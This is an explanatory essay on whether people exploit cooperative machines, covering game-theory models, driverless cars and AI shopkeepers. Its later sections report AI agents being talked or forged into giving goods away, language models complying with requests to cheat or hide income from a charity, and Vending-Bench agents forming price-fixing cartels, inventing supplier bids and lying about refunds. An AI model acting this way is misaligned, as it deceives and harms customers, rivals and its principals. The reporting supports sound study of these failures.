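2. Everybody plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with everybody else. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*.
3. The computer picks one person and a possible role model, and compares their average earnings.
4. The person copies the role model's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference in earnings.
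5. The computer repeats this many times and records how many people end up cooperating.

The rule in the fourth step is

probability of copying = 1/(1 + e^(−β × (role model's earnings − own earnings))).

The number β sets how much earnings affect whom people copy. When β is zero, they copy another person with a probability of one half, whatever that person earns. When β is large, they almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never someone who earns less.

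Booker and colleagues compared "Samaritan" AI agents, which help everyone, including defectors, with "discriminatory" agents, which help only people who cooperate. The name "Samaritan" recalls Buchanan's dilemma, but nobody here chooses whether to become needy.

In a large population with Samaritans, a defector always earns *c* more than a cooperator, however many Samaritans there are, because both receive the same help and only the cooperator gives up *c* to help others. But players can also copy the Samaritans, who never change their behaviour. A defector copies a cooperator with probability *s* = 1/(1 + e^(βc)), and a cooperator copies a defector with probability 1 − *s*.

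Suppose that only a few defectors are left, and that a share α of the whole population is Samaritan AI. Almost any role model a defector meets is a cooperator, whom she copies with probability *s*. Cooperators can learn to defect only from the human part of the population, which is 1 − α of the total. The last defectors disappear if

*s* > (1 − α)(1 − *s*), which means α > 1 − e^(−βc).

(The general formula in the preprint reduces to this threshold, though the simplified version that Booker and colleagues give does not.)

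Discriminatory agents influence people only through earnings. A person can't pick up a new behavior by copying one, because it always does what she is already doing. A cooperator receives *b* from each of these agents and a defector receives nothing, so the advantage of cooperating is α*b* − *c*, which is positive when α is greater than *c*/*b*.

The table shows what share of the population must be AI before everyone else ends up cooperating, when *c* is 1 and *b* is 2.

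| β | Chance that a defector copies a cooperator | Share needed with Samaritan AI | Share needed with discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99% | 50% |

Samaritans do better when β is low, and discriminatory agents do better when it is high. With these payoffs, the switch happens at a β of about 0.69. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in populations of 100 people, and similar results when agents played only with their neighbours on a grid or a network. They describe low β as a slow-moving society, in which people are cautious about changing their behaviour, and high β as a fast-moving one.

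People with a low β still change their behavior, but they pay little attention to whether the change benefits them. The Samaritans succeed because people imitate them without much noticing how badly the Samaritans themselves do. Zimmaro and colleagues found something similar when people could tell humans and AI apart, with higher cooperation if people disregarded how well the AI was doing. The experiments with real people give little reason to expect this kind of imitation. Many participants who met a cooperative machine saw a chance to exploit it, which is closer to how somebody with a high β behaves.

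In a 2026 study in *npj Complexity*, Hintze and Adami reached a less hopeful result for unconditional cooperation. A news report on the study, *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026), refers to "human players", but the players were 1,024 simulated individuals evolving over 10,000 generations.

Hintze and Adami used a public goods game with groups of five players. Each player can put in one unit, and the pot grows by a factor of *r* before all five share it equally. A contributor gets back *r*/5 of her own unit, so a selfish player contributes only if *r* is at least 5. Hintze and Adami then replaced some of each player's partners with AI agents and tried three rules for the agents.

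When the agents always contributed, the simulated players cooperated no more than before. The agents made the pot larger for everyone, but a player still got back *r*/5 from contributing her own unit. When each player could decide how the agents around her behaved, she set them to contribute and withheld her own unit. The agents' contributions reduced their own payoffs, not hers.

Under the third rule, the agents mirrored the player, contributing if she did and withholding if she did not. Let ρ be the share of her four partners who are AI agents. Her decision to contribute now brings in 4ρ further units besides her own, so contributing pays if

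*r*(4ρ + 1)/5 ≥ 1, which means *r* ≥ 5/(4ρ + 1).

If half of her partners are agents, the pot only has to grow by a factor of 1.67 instead of 5. If all of them are, any growth is enough.

The two models disagree about unconditional helpers because they make different assumptions about imitation. In the model by Booker and colleagues, people can copy an AI agent. In Hintze and Adami's model, people can copy only each other, so an agent can influence them only by changing what their own choices earn, and an agent that always contributes doesn't change that. The models agree about conditional helpers. In a two-player public goods game, the condition for mirroring agents and the condition for discriminatory agents are the same formula.

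Both teams assume that the agents read people perfectly, and that people either care only about payoffs or copy those who do well. Hintze and Adami also let each agent mirror one central player. In a real group, an agent can't mirror two people who behave differently, and when Mutzner and colleagues tried a bot that matched the group's average, people's contributions hardly changed. Neither model counts the machines' losses as harm to anybody, so in both models a generous machine that everybody exploits does no harm beyond failing to improve people's behavior. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the fair agent won more cooperation than the cooperative one. This is consistent with the models' results, which favor conditional agents, but the experiment tested neither model.

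### Machines that learn from exploitation

The agents in these models follow a rule that never changes. Karpus and colleagues worried that later machines may learn from how people treat them and become less cooperative. They wrote that the fault would then "not be in our algorithms but in ourselves".

Terrucha and colleagues note that producers want to guarantee what a product does, and that letting it adapt extensively while in use may be risky. But a company that prevents this can still train the next version of an agent on records of the last one's encounters.

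Hintze and Adami acknowledge that a mirroring agent also copies bad behaviour. But it mirrors each person separately, so a player who withholds her unit bears the loss herself. An agent that learns from the pooled records of a million people responds to their average behaviour. One person barely changes that average, so the agent's learning gives her no extra reason to behave well. If enough people take what they can, the machine becomes less generous to everyone, including those who treated it well.

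## Self-driving cars that give way

The road is the best place outside the laboratory to check whether people take advantage of cooperative machines, because driverless taxis deal with strangers all day. For years the taxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave way to almost everybody. Waymo then made them more assertive. If it did so because other drivers kept pushing in, this would be a real case of what Karpus and colleagues feared, that machines would become less cooperative because of how people treat them.

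### A narrow gap

Suppose a parked van leaves room for only one car, and two cars approach from opposite directions. This is a game of Chicken. With the payoffs Karpus and colleagues used, a driver who meets a car that always yields does best by pushing on, which earns her 100 points instead of 70 and leaves the yielding car with 20.

Those payoffs make a collision no worse than coming away with nothing. Suppose instead that it costs her *L* points, and let ε be the chance that the other car does not stop. Pushing on earns her 100(1 − ε) − *L*ε on average, and giving way earns her 70(1 − ε) + 20ε. Pushing on is better only if

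ε < 30/(*L* + 50).

When *L* is zero, she should push on unless the other car is at least 60% likely to keep coming. When *L* is 10,000, a 0.3% chance is enough to make her wait. Some human drivers are drunk or looking at their phones, and the small risk of meeting one deters people from pushing past all the careful drivers who would have stopped. A driverless car that brakes every time removes that risk. The temptation to push on comes from the car's reliability and doesn't depend on its benevolence, because a manufacturer that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would build a car that is just as easy to push past.

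### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory to model a pedestrian and a human driver at a crosswalk. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian yielded. When Millard-Ball replaced the human driver with a self-driving car, the pedestrian crossed first.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), his summary published when the article first came out online, explains that pedestrians today usually wait even where they have the right of way. They have far more to lose from a collision than the driver does, and the driver might be inattentive or drunk. A driverless car is neither and follows the law. A good way to win at Chicken is to prefer a crash to losing, which a driverless car cannot do. Pedestrians, however, gain by acting unpredictably, since stepping into the street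 may be enough to make the car slow down.

Millard-Ball predicted that driverless cars would be slow in dense city centres and that some trips would shift to walking and cycling. UC Santa Cruz adds that this slowness might hold back their adoption. Driverless cars could even take advantage of each other by cutting in ahead of one that is sure to brake. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements and penalising jaywalkers, or by giving the streets over to pedestrians and moving passenger drop-offs to the edge of the district.

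He presented the second option as an opportunity, which makes it harder to count the pedestrians as exploiters. Somebody who walks out at a crosswalk where the law gives her priority is only using a right she already had, unlike the driver at the narrow gap. The car's passengers lose time, but they used to gain it because pedestrians were too frightened to insist on their rights.

The model assumes that the car has room to brake and obeys the law, and that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caution that people may keep waiting if they can't tell. Suppose, in the formula above, that a collision costs 10,000 points, that one human driver in a hundred would fail to stop, and that driverless cars always stop. A pedestrian who can recognise a driverless car can step out in front of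 it even if it is the only one in town, but a pedestrian who can't should keep waiting until about 70% of the cars are driverless.

### What people do around driverless cars

The largest field comparison uses recordings that Waymo's cars made in American traffic. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second scenes for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another car. They found 706 such cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 ahead of a human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human-driven car. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small relative to the variation in gaps (a little over a fifth of a standard deviation). It remained when the researchers compared only cases in which the cars behind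 were travelling at similar speeds.

Drivers left less than ten metres in 68% of cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, compared with 52% ahead of a human-driven car. But they left less than five metres in 9% of cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, compared with 14% ahead of a human-driven car, so they were not more reckless by every measure.

Alhuraish and colleagues consider two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will not speed up to shut them out. Or they may have noticed that it brakes smoothly and concluded, perhaps without thinking about it, that a shorter gap is safe. The researchers take the speeds as support for exploitation, because the two cars' speeds differed more when the car behind was a Waymo. However, the car cutting in was usually the faster one, by a median of 6.9 km/h ahead of a Waymo and 3.8 km/h ahead of a human-driven car. A faster car in front is pulling away, which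 makes a short gap less dangerous. The speeds may therefore explain part of the difference in gaps without being evidence of the drivers' motives.

Another problem, acknowledged in the paper, is that a Waymo leaves more room ahead of it than most drivers do, so it is easier to move in front of it. The paper also gives a puzzling median of 12.1 metres for the smallest distance during the whole lane change ahead of a Waymo. The smallest distance cannot be larger than the gap at any one moment of the same lane change.

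Even if every extra short gap came from drivers exploiting the car, each one slowed it very little. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the typical Waymo slowed by 2.4 km/h and the typical human-driven car by 1.4 km/h.

Drivers may respond more to what they have heard about the car than to how it moves. *In the driver's mind* (2024), a study of overtaking, compares earlier experiments on the gaps people accept. In two of them, the researchers told participants how the automated car would behave, and participants accepted shorter gaps in front of it. In the experiments where participants were not told this, there was no significant difference. This fits the warning by Karpus and colleagues that publicity about benevolent machines would make them easier to exploit, though the overtaking study offers this explanation only as a hypothesis to investigate.

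*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes field experiments in which drivers followed an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated. In another field test, with 18 participants, drivers accepted smaller gaps and kept closer to automated cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites earlier work with similar results, including abrupt merges in front of automated cars. It also cites researchers who object that drivers are responding to their own trust in the technology, not to how the car drives. This objection is weaker than it looks, because drivers can exploit the car's braking only if they trust it to brake.

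Some drivers are more inclined than others to take advantage of automated cars. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, showed 36 American drivers videos of traffic situations and asked what they would do. A questionnaire had sorted the drivers into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups of 12. The aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human-driven one, while the defensive drivers treated the two alike. The aggressive and moderate drivers also felt more anxious and less comfortable following an automated car, so irritation or unease may have influenced their answers. These results are stated intentions from a small sample. Aggressive drivers made up 31% of the people who took the screening questionnaire.

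The evidence on pedestrians comes mostly from surveys. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people, who reported a significantly higher intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations. They also saw less risk from automated vehicles and trusted them more. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross in front of them. If mistrust governed how people treat these cars, pedestrians would be more reluctant to cross in front of them.

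He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, sent observers to ride in driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, for two weeks. The observers recorded 367 times when the taxis braked hard to avoid pedestrians, cyclists, or vehicles that were too close or rushing in. But the team did not ride in ordinary taxis on the same streets for comparison, and a cyclist who makes a taxi brake may not have looked.

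All these cars were built to be cautious, but two studies tested cars that sometimes refused to yield. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator drove differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) used a real vehicle, and each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. When a collision was possible, the vehicle randomly slowed down or kept its speed, and it was more likely to slow down as the pedestrian got closer.

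The pedestrians got through first in 57% of the conflicts. This is weak evidence about ordinary streets, because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close, and the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second. The three emergency stops are more informative. A person sitting in the vehicle could cut the power at any moment, and the volunteers who forced the stops said that they had been testing that person on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard.

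InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* reports on a TikTok video in which Riley Rojas says she goes first at stop signs even when it is the Waymo's turn, because she knows the car will stop. This is an anecdote about one driver, but it shows that both parts of the definition of exploitation can occur on a real street, since she expects the car to cooperate and takes its turn for that reason.

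### Waymo's more assertive cars

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that Waymo's cars were long the most polite on the road in San Francisco. When one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it waited. The cars were also tiresome to be stuck behind. One regular passenger stopped using them for trips downtown after one sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture.

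In the same article, published on 2 December 2025, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that vehicles become disruptive when they are too passive. He gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. A human driver would cross the double yellow line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

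The idea that people were taking advantage of the cars came from Bindley, who compared the cars to a nice guy who is tired of it. The print headline, "Waymos Are Done Being Nice", made the same point. Ludwick's quoted remarks don't mention it, so this account of the motive, though natural, is the newspaper's and not the company's.

Much of the article's evidence of rule-bending is also anecdotal. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. A man said that one began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, did see a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver, according to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* (2025).

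Self-driving cars have had more serious trouble with school buses. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus that had stopped to let students off. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes that school year by 1 December. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December for a software fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining the fix on 9 November 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was in place. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

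At least one of these incidents had a cause other than the new assertiveness. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which describes federal investigators' preliminary findings, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

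Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after cars had driven into construction zones, and resumed them in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, 2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. The regulators objected that the cars mishandled road closures and police vehicles. Nothing in their complaint suggests that other drivers had been exploiting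 the cars.

The cars' overall safety record looks good but is hard to interpret. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

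*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that independent researchers were not convinced robotaxis are safer. Waymo had driven about 127 million miles by then, mostly on slower city streets, and its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes without being directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, or about 1.6 deaths over the same distance, so two fatal crashes don't show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous. The researchers also objected that Waymo keeps changing its software. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, proposed restarting the count after each major update. Without separate counts, we can't tell from the falling crash rate whether the more assertive software is safer or more dangerous than the deferential version.

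### Exploitation or poor driving

If exploitation drove the change, the Waymo case strongly supports Deroy's argument. In that case, people took advantage of a cooperative machine, the company responded by making it drive more like a human, and everybody was worse off, including the man on his way to the gym. But the company may have changed the cars simply because they drove badly.

Ludwick's own example points to bad driving by the self-driving car, since neither a delivery truck that blocks a lane nor people unloading furniture are exploiting the car behind them. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier research on what it calls the halting problem, in which self-driving cars stop in traffic for no apparent reason, or seem to wait for another car and then start just as it does. A driver who goes ahead of such a car may only be trying to end the confusion. Ma and Zhang cite an analysis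 in which rear-end collisions made up 64% of crashes between automated and human-driven cars, but only 28% of crashes between human drivers. One plausible reason is that the drivers behind did not expect the automated cars to stop.

Both explanations can be true, since a passive car holds up traffic for longer if other drivers keep taking its turn. But the public evidence better supports poor driving as the reason for Waymo's change. Some people clearly exploited the cars, but nobody has shown that they did so often enough to matter to the company.

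Waymo's driving logs could settle much of this. They could show how much of a car's waiting time at stop signs passed while somebody else took its turn, and how much passed while the way was clear. Exploitation also takes some learning, so drivers in a new city should push in more often as they get to know the cars, and less often after an update makes the cars assertive. Poor driving would cause about the same trouble from the first week. (Videos like Rojas's blur this test, because drivers can learn about the cars before any arrive.)

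A further experiment could run the same software in marked cars and in cars that look ordinary. If drivers pushed in front of both equally often, they would be reacting to hesitant driving. If they did it more to the marked cars, their beliefs about driverless cars would be the cause, and asking some of them what they had expected the cars to do would help separate exploitation from mistrust. The experiment could also include human drivers told to be just as deferential, because people may push past anybody who lets them.

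The quickest test would be to repeat the measurement by Alhuraish and colleagues with newer recordings. They used recordings Waymo had released by 2021, years before the company described its cars as assertive. The two-metre difference should have shrunk since then if drivers were cutting in close because the old cars never resisted, but it should still be there if drivers had only learned that the cars brake smoothly.

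## AI agents that sell, bargain and carry out requests

A self-driving car that gives way loses a few seconds, but an AI agent that runs a shop can lose its principal's money by granting concessions to customers who simply ask for them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how one of the company's language models ran a small shop for Anthropic employees for about a month in 2025.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

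The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, partnered with Anthropic on the project and restocked the shop. The shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, order stock, set prices, keep notes and chat with customers on Slack, an office messaging service.

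Customers soon found that Claudius gave in when pressed. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let other people use these to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube (a heavy metal block that had become an office craze). It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one pointed out that employees were "99% of your customers", Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. It later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

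A 25% discount can reduce profit by far more than 25%. Suppose an item costs the shop $10 and sells for $20. With the discount the customer pays $15, so the profit per sale falls from $10 to $5 and the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same. If the item's normal price were below $13.33, every discounted sale would lose money.

The shop lost money, but only partly because of discounts. Its balance fell most sharply when Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, then bought a large number to sell for less than it had paid. It made other mistakes when nobody was pressing it. One customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online for all six, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero that staff could get free from a fridge next to the shop. For a while it also told customers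 to send payments to an account it had made up.

### Three faults in one shopkeeper

Turning down an $85 profit was a failure of competence. The agent didn't do what its principal wanted, and no customer gained from it. A better model with better tools should make fewer such mistakes, regardless of what people think of machines.

An AI shopkeeper that gives a customer free chips is being kind to the wrong party. Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. A chatbot asked to improve a letter should usually help the person asking. But a shop's customer is on the other side of the deal, and the agent's principal pays for whatever the agent gives her.

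Claudius also had a predictable strategy, which customers could learn and use. Suppose that asking for a discount costs a customer *e* in effort, and that the agent grants a discount worth *d* with probability *g*. Asking is worthwhile when

*g* × *d* > *e*.

If sending a message takes ten cents' worth of effort and the discount is worth $5, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 2%. Customers would therefore keep asking even if the agent refused nearly all of them at random, so making it less predictable would do little good. Reliably refusing would stop them, even though it is just as predictable as reliably agreeing.

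### What changed the result

A second post, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shop did much better later that year. Anthropic moved it to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it more tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser, keep track of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and counts this among the most effective changes. Customers paid more and waited longer, but weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The business also opened branches in New York and London.

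Another change was the addition of a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it granted about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite Seymour.

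Buchanan's Samaritan could protect herself by handing the decision to someone who would not give in. Seymour was a poor choice for this role because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A compulsory price check is a better commitment because it applies however nicely the customer asks.

It is unclear how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the models, tools and instructions. The customers, who were employees, were also getting tired of pressing for deals, which would have reduced the discounts by itself. Some moved on to other tricks. They tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and Claudius once announced that an employee had been elected head of the business. Anthropic thought the models were still making business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

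Whether these customers exploited anybody is debatable. They were having fun, and Anthropic wanted to learn how the shop would fail, so it had more or less accepted in advance that it would pay for the free chips. Their behaviour shows how easy it was to take advantage of such an agent, but is weak evidence of how often ordinary shoppers would try. The customers also had little to gain. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales across seven machines, or roughly $28 per person.

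### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* agreed to host the same kind of shop for its own staff. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the three-week trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and kept strictly to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter spent hours, and more than 140 messages, persuading it to hold a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. A colleague then accused it of breaking an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000, although the newspaper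 returned the PlayStation.

One person spent hours typing, which is a lot of effort for free snacks, but the resulting zero price applied to the whole newsroom. By contrast, someone who wears down a human shop assistant usually gets one discount, and the next customer has to start again.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had a second agent, Seymour Cash. At first it refused price cuts and special requests. The reporter who had persuaded the first version to make everything free then produced forged documents in which a board suspended the profit-making side of the business. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them, and made everything free again.

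That second collapse was mostly due to poor competence rather than kindness. The agents had been turning down people who simply asked, and gave in when they mistook a forgery for an order from people entitled to give one. A mean shopkeeper who obeyed his board and could not spot a fake would have done the same. Dishonest people can still exploit this kind of incompetence. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversations had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, so that it lost track of its goals. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that ran the test, added that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones the company offers to the public.

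### What a soft bargainer costs

Andon Labs tests how AI agents buy as well as sell in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted supplier prices roughly double those its predecessor, Opus 4.7, obtained. It also sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run.

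Suppose a can sells for $3. An agent that buys it for $1 makes $2 for its principal, while one that pays $2 makes $1. The softer bargainer loses half the profit on every can before it deals with any customers.

Opus 4.8 was also the better behaved of the two. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking that it had seen in other recent Claude models. But Opus 4.8's poor results do not show that decent agents bargain badly, because two of its mistakes helped no one. It left its machine mostly empty, and in a version of the test with competitors it charged far more than they did for a Coke and would not lower the price when sales stopped. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At its highest reasoning setting, the model produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its records more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though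 still worse than Opus 4.7.

These suppliers were simulated, so the test measures what weak bargaining costs, not whether people push harder when they know an agent is accommodating. Being pleasant may not protect an agent much. In the Chinese experiment with GPT-4 agents, people found the cooperative agent more courteous than the fair one but cooperated with it less.

### Using an obliging agent against other people

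Outsiders took advantage of the shop's agent at its principal's expense, but a principal can also use an obliging agent to take advantage of outsiders. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

Participants rolled a die ten times, saw the results in private, and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, while others gave the job to a machine in one of three ways.

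| Who reported, and how the participant instructed the machine | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | 95% |
| The machine, after the participant specified a report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| The machine, after the participant chose example data to train it | about 50% |
| The machine, after the participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

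The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to use the machine, and the half or so who did behaved much like participants in the first. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable. A participant who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed an interest in money and can leave the machine to work out how to make it, without telling it to lie by writing "report a six when I roll a two".

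The 15% figure for the dial probably exaggerates the contrast. The dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest, so a participant who chose the setting next to it was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues used the reported numbers instead of these categories.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and language models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. About half of the human agents refused requests for full cheating, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions, while the language models overwhelmingly complied.

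In the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents carried out between about 25% and 40%, depending on the task. Participants reported that about 15 in every 100 instructions asked for full cheating. Machines that comply 95% of the time would carry out about 14 of those, and humans four to six. Total cheating can therefore more than double without anyone becoming less honest, because machines refuse less often than human agents do.

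Cheating in the die-roll task takes money only from the researchers. In a fourth study, it took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax on it to the Red Cross, so every dollar they hid moved 35 cents from the charity to themselves. The language models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, which was less often than in the die-roll task but still more often than the human agents did. This time people also asked for slightly more cheating from the machines, wanting them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

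An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each participant's instructions, reduced the models' cheating more than any other method the researchers tried. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective, which is a problem because nobody can write a specific ban for every task in advance.

The machines were competent, since they did what people asked, but they were not benevolent in the sense that Deroy's argument needs, because a benevolent agent would also have cared about the Red Cross. They favoured their principals over a charity. Claudius instead favoured its customers over its principal, but it too pleased whoever was giving it instructions. Better dispositions would have prevented much of the cheating if they had led the AI agents to refuse as often as the human agents, who gave up money when they refused.

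The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, but some newer models still have the fault. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes assisting fraud among the failures it describes in frontier models acting as autonomous agents. Its case studies can show that a model sometimes does this, but not how often.

### Shopkeepers that turned ruthless

By early 2026 some shop-running agents had the opposite reputation to Claudius. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished Vending-Bench 2 with just over $8,000 on average, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When Opus 4.6 competed with other AI agents, it formed a price-fixing cartel. According to Andon Labs, recent Claude models had also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

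The behaviour returned in Claude Fable 5, after the milder Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier it had a cheaper quote from a rival distributor. In a separate set of simulations, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In its reasoning during one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered passing it off as "market stabilization".

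Claude Opus 5 followed in July. In the version of the test without competitors, its average final balance was about $11,182, the highest so far, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that its methods included inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Breaking the agreements may have helped customers if any of them were to fix prices. Anthropic had said days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

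These results suggest that agents are becoming more competent, though unevenly, as Opus 4.8's weak result shows. An agent that ignores complaints no longer favors customers at its principal's expense. But it now behaves much like the machines that hid income from the Red Cross, because it serves its principal at others' expense. The test encourages this by scoring only the final bank balance, much like a dial turned all the way to "maximize profit". Unlike this test, the die-roll study did not leave a language model to find its own way of making money.

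It is much harder to judge from a simulation whether the newer agents are still easy to predict, and so to take advantage of. The customers were not real, and the agents sometimes took that into account in their reasoning. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It might treat real people better, or it might still give away a tungsten cube to someone who keeps asking. Suppliers could also respond strategically to Opus 5, since those who learn that it invents rival bids have good reason to ignore the real ones.

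An AI agent doesn't seem to need to be ruthless to run a shop well. In the five competitive runs that Andon Labs reported for Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices, yet it finished ahead of Fable 5, which proposed every cartel.

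## Misreporting to a machine that serves several people

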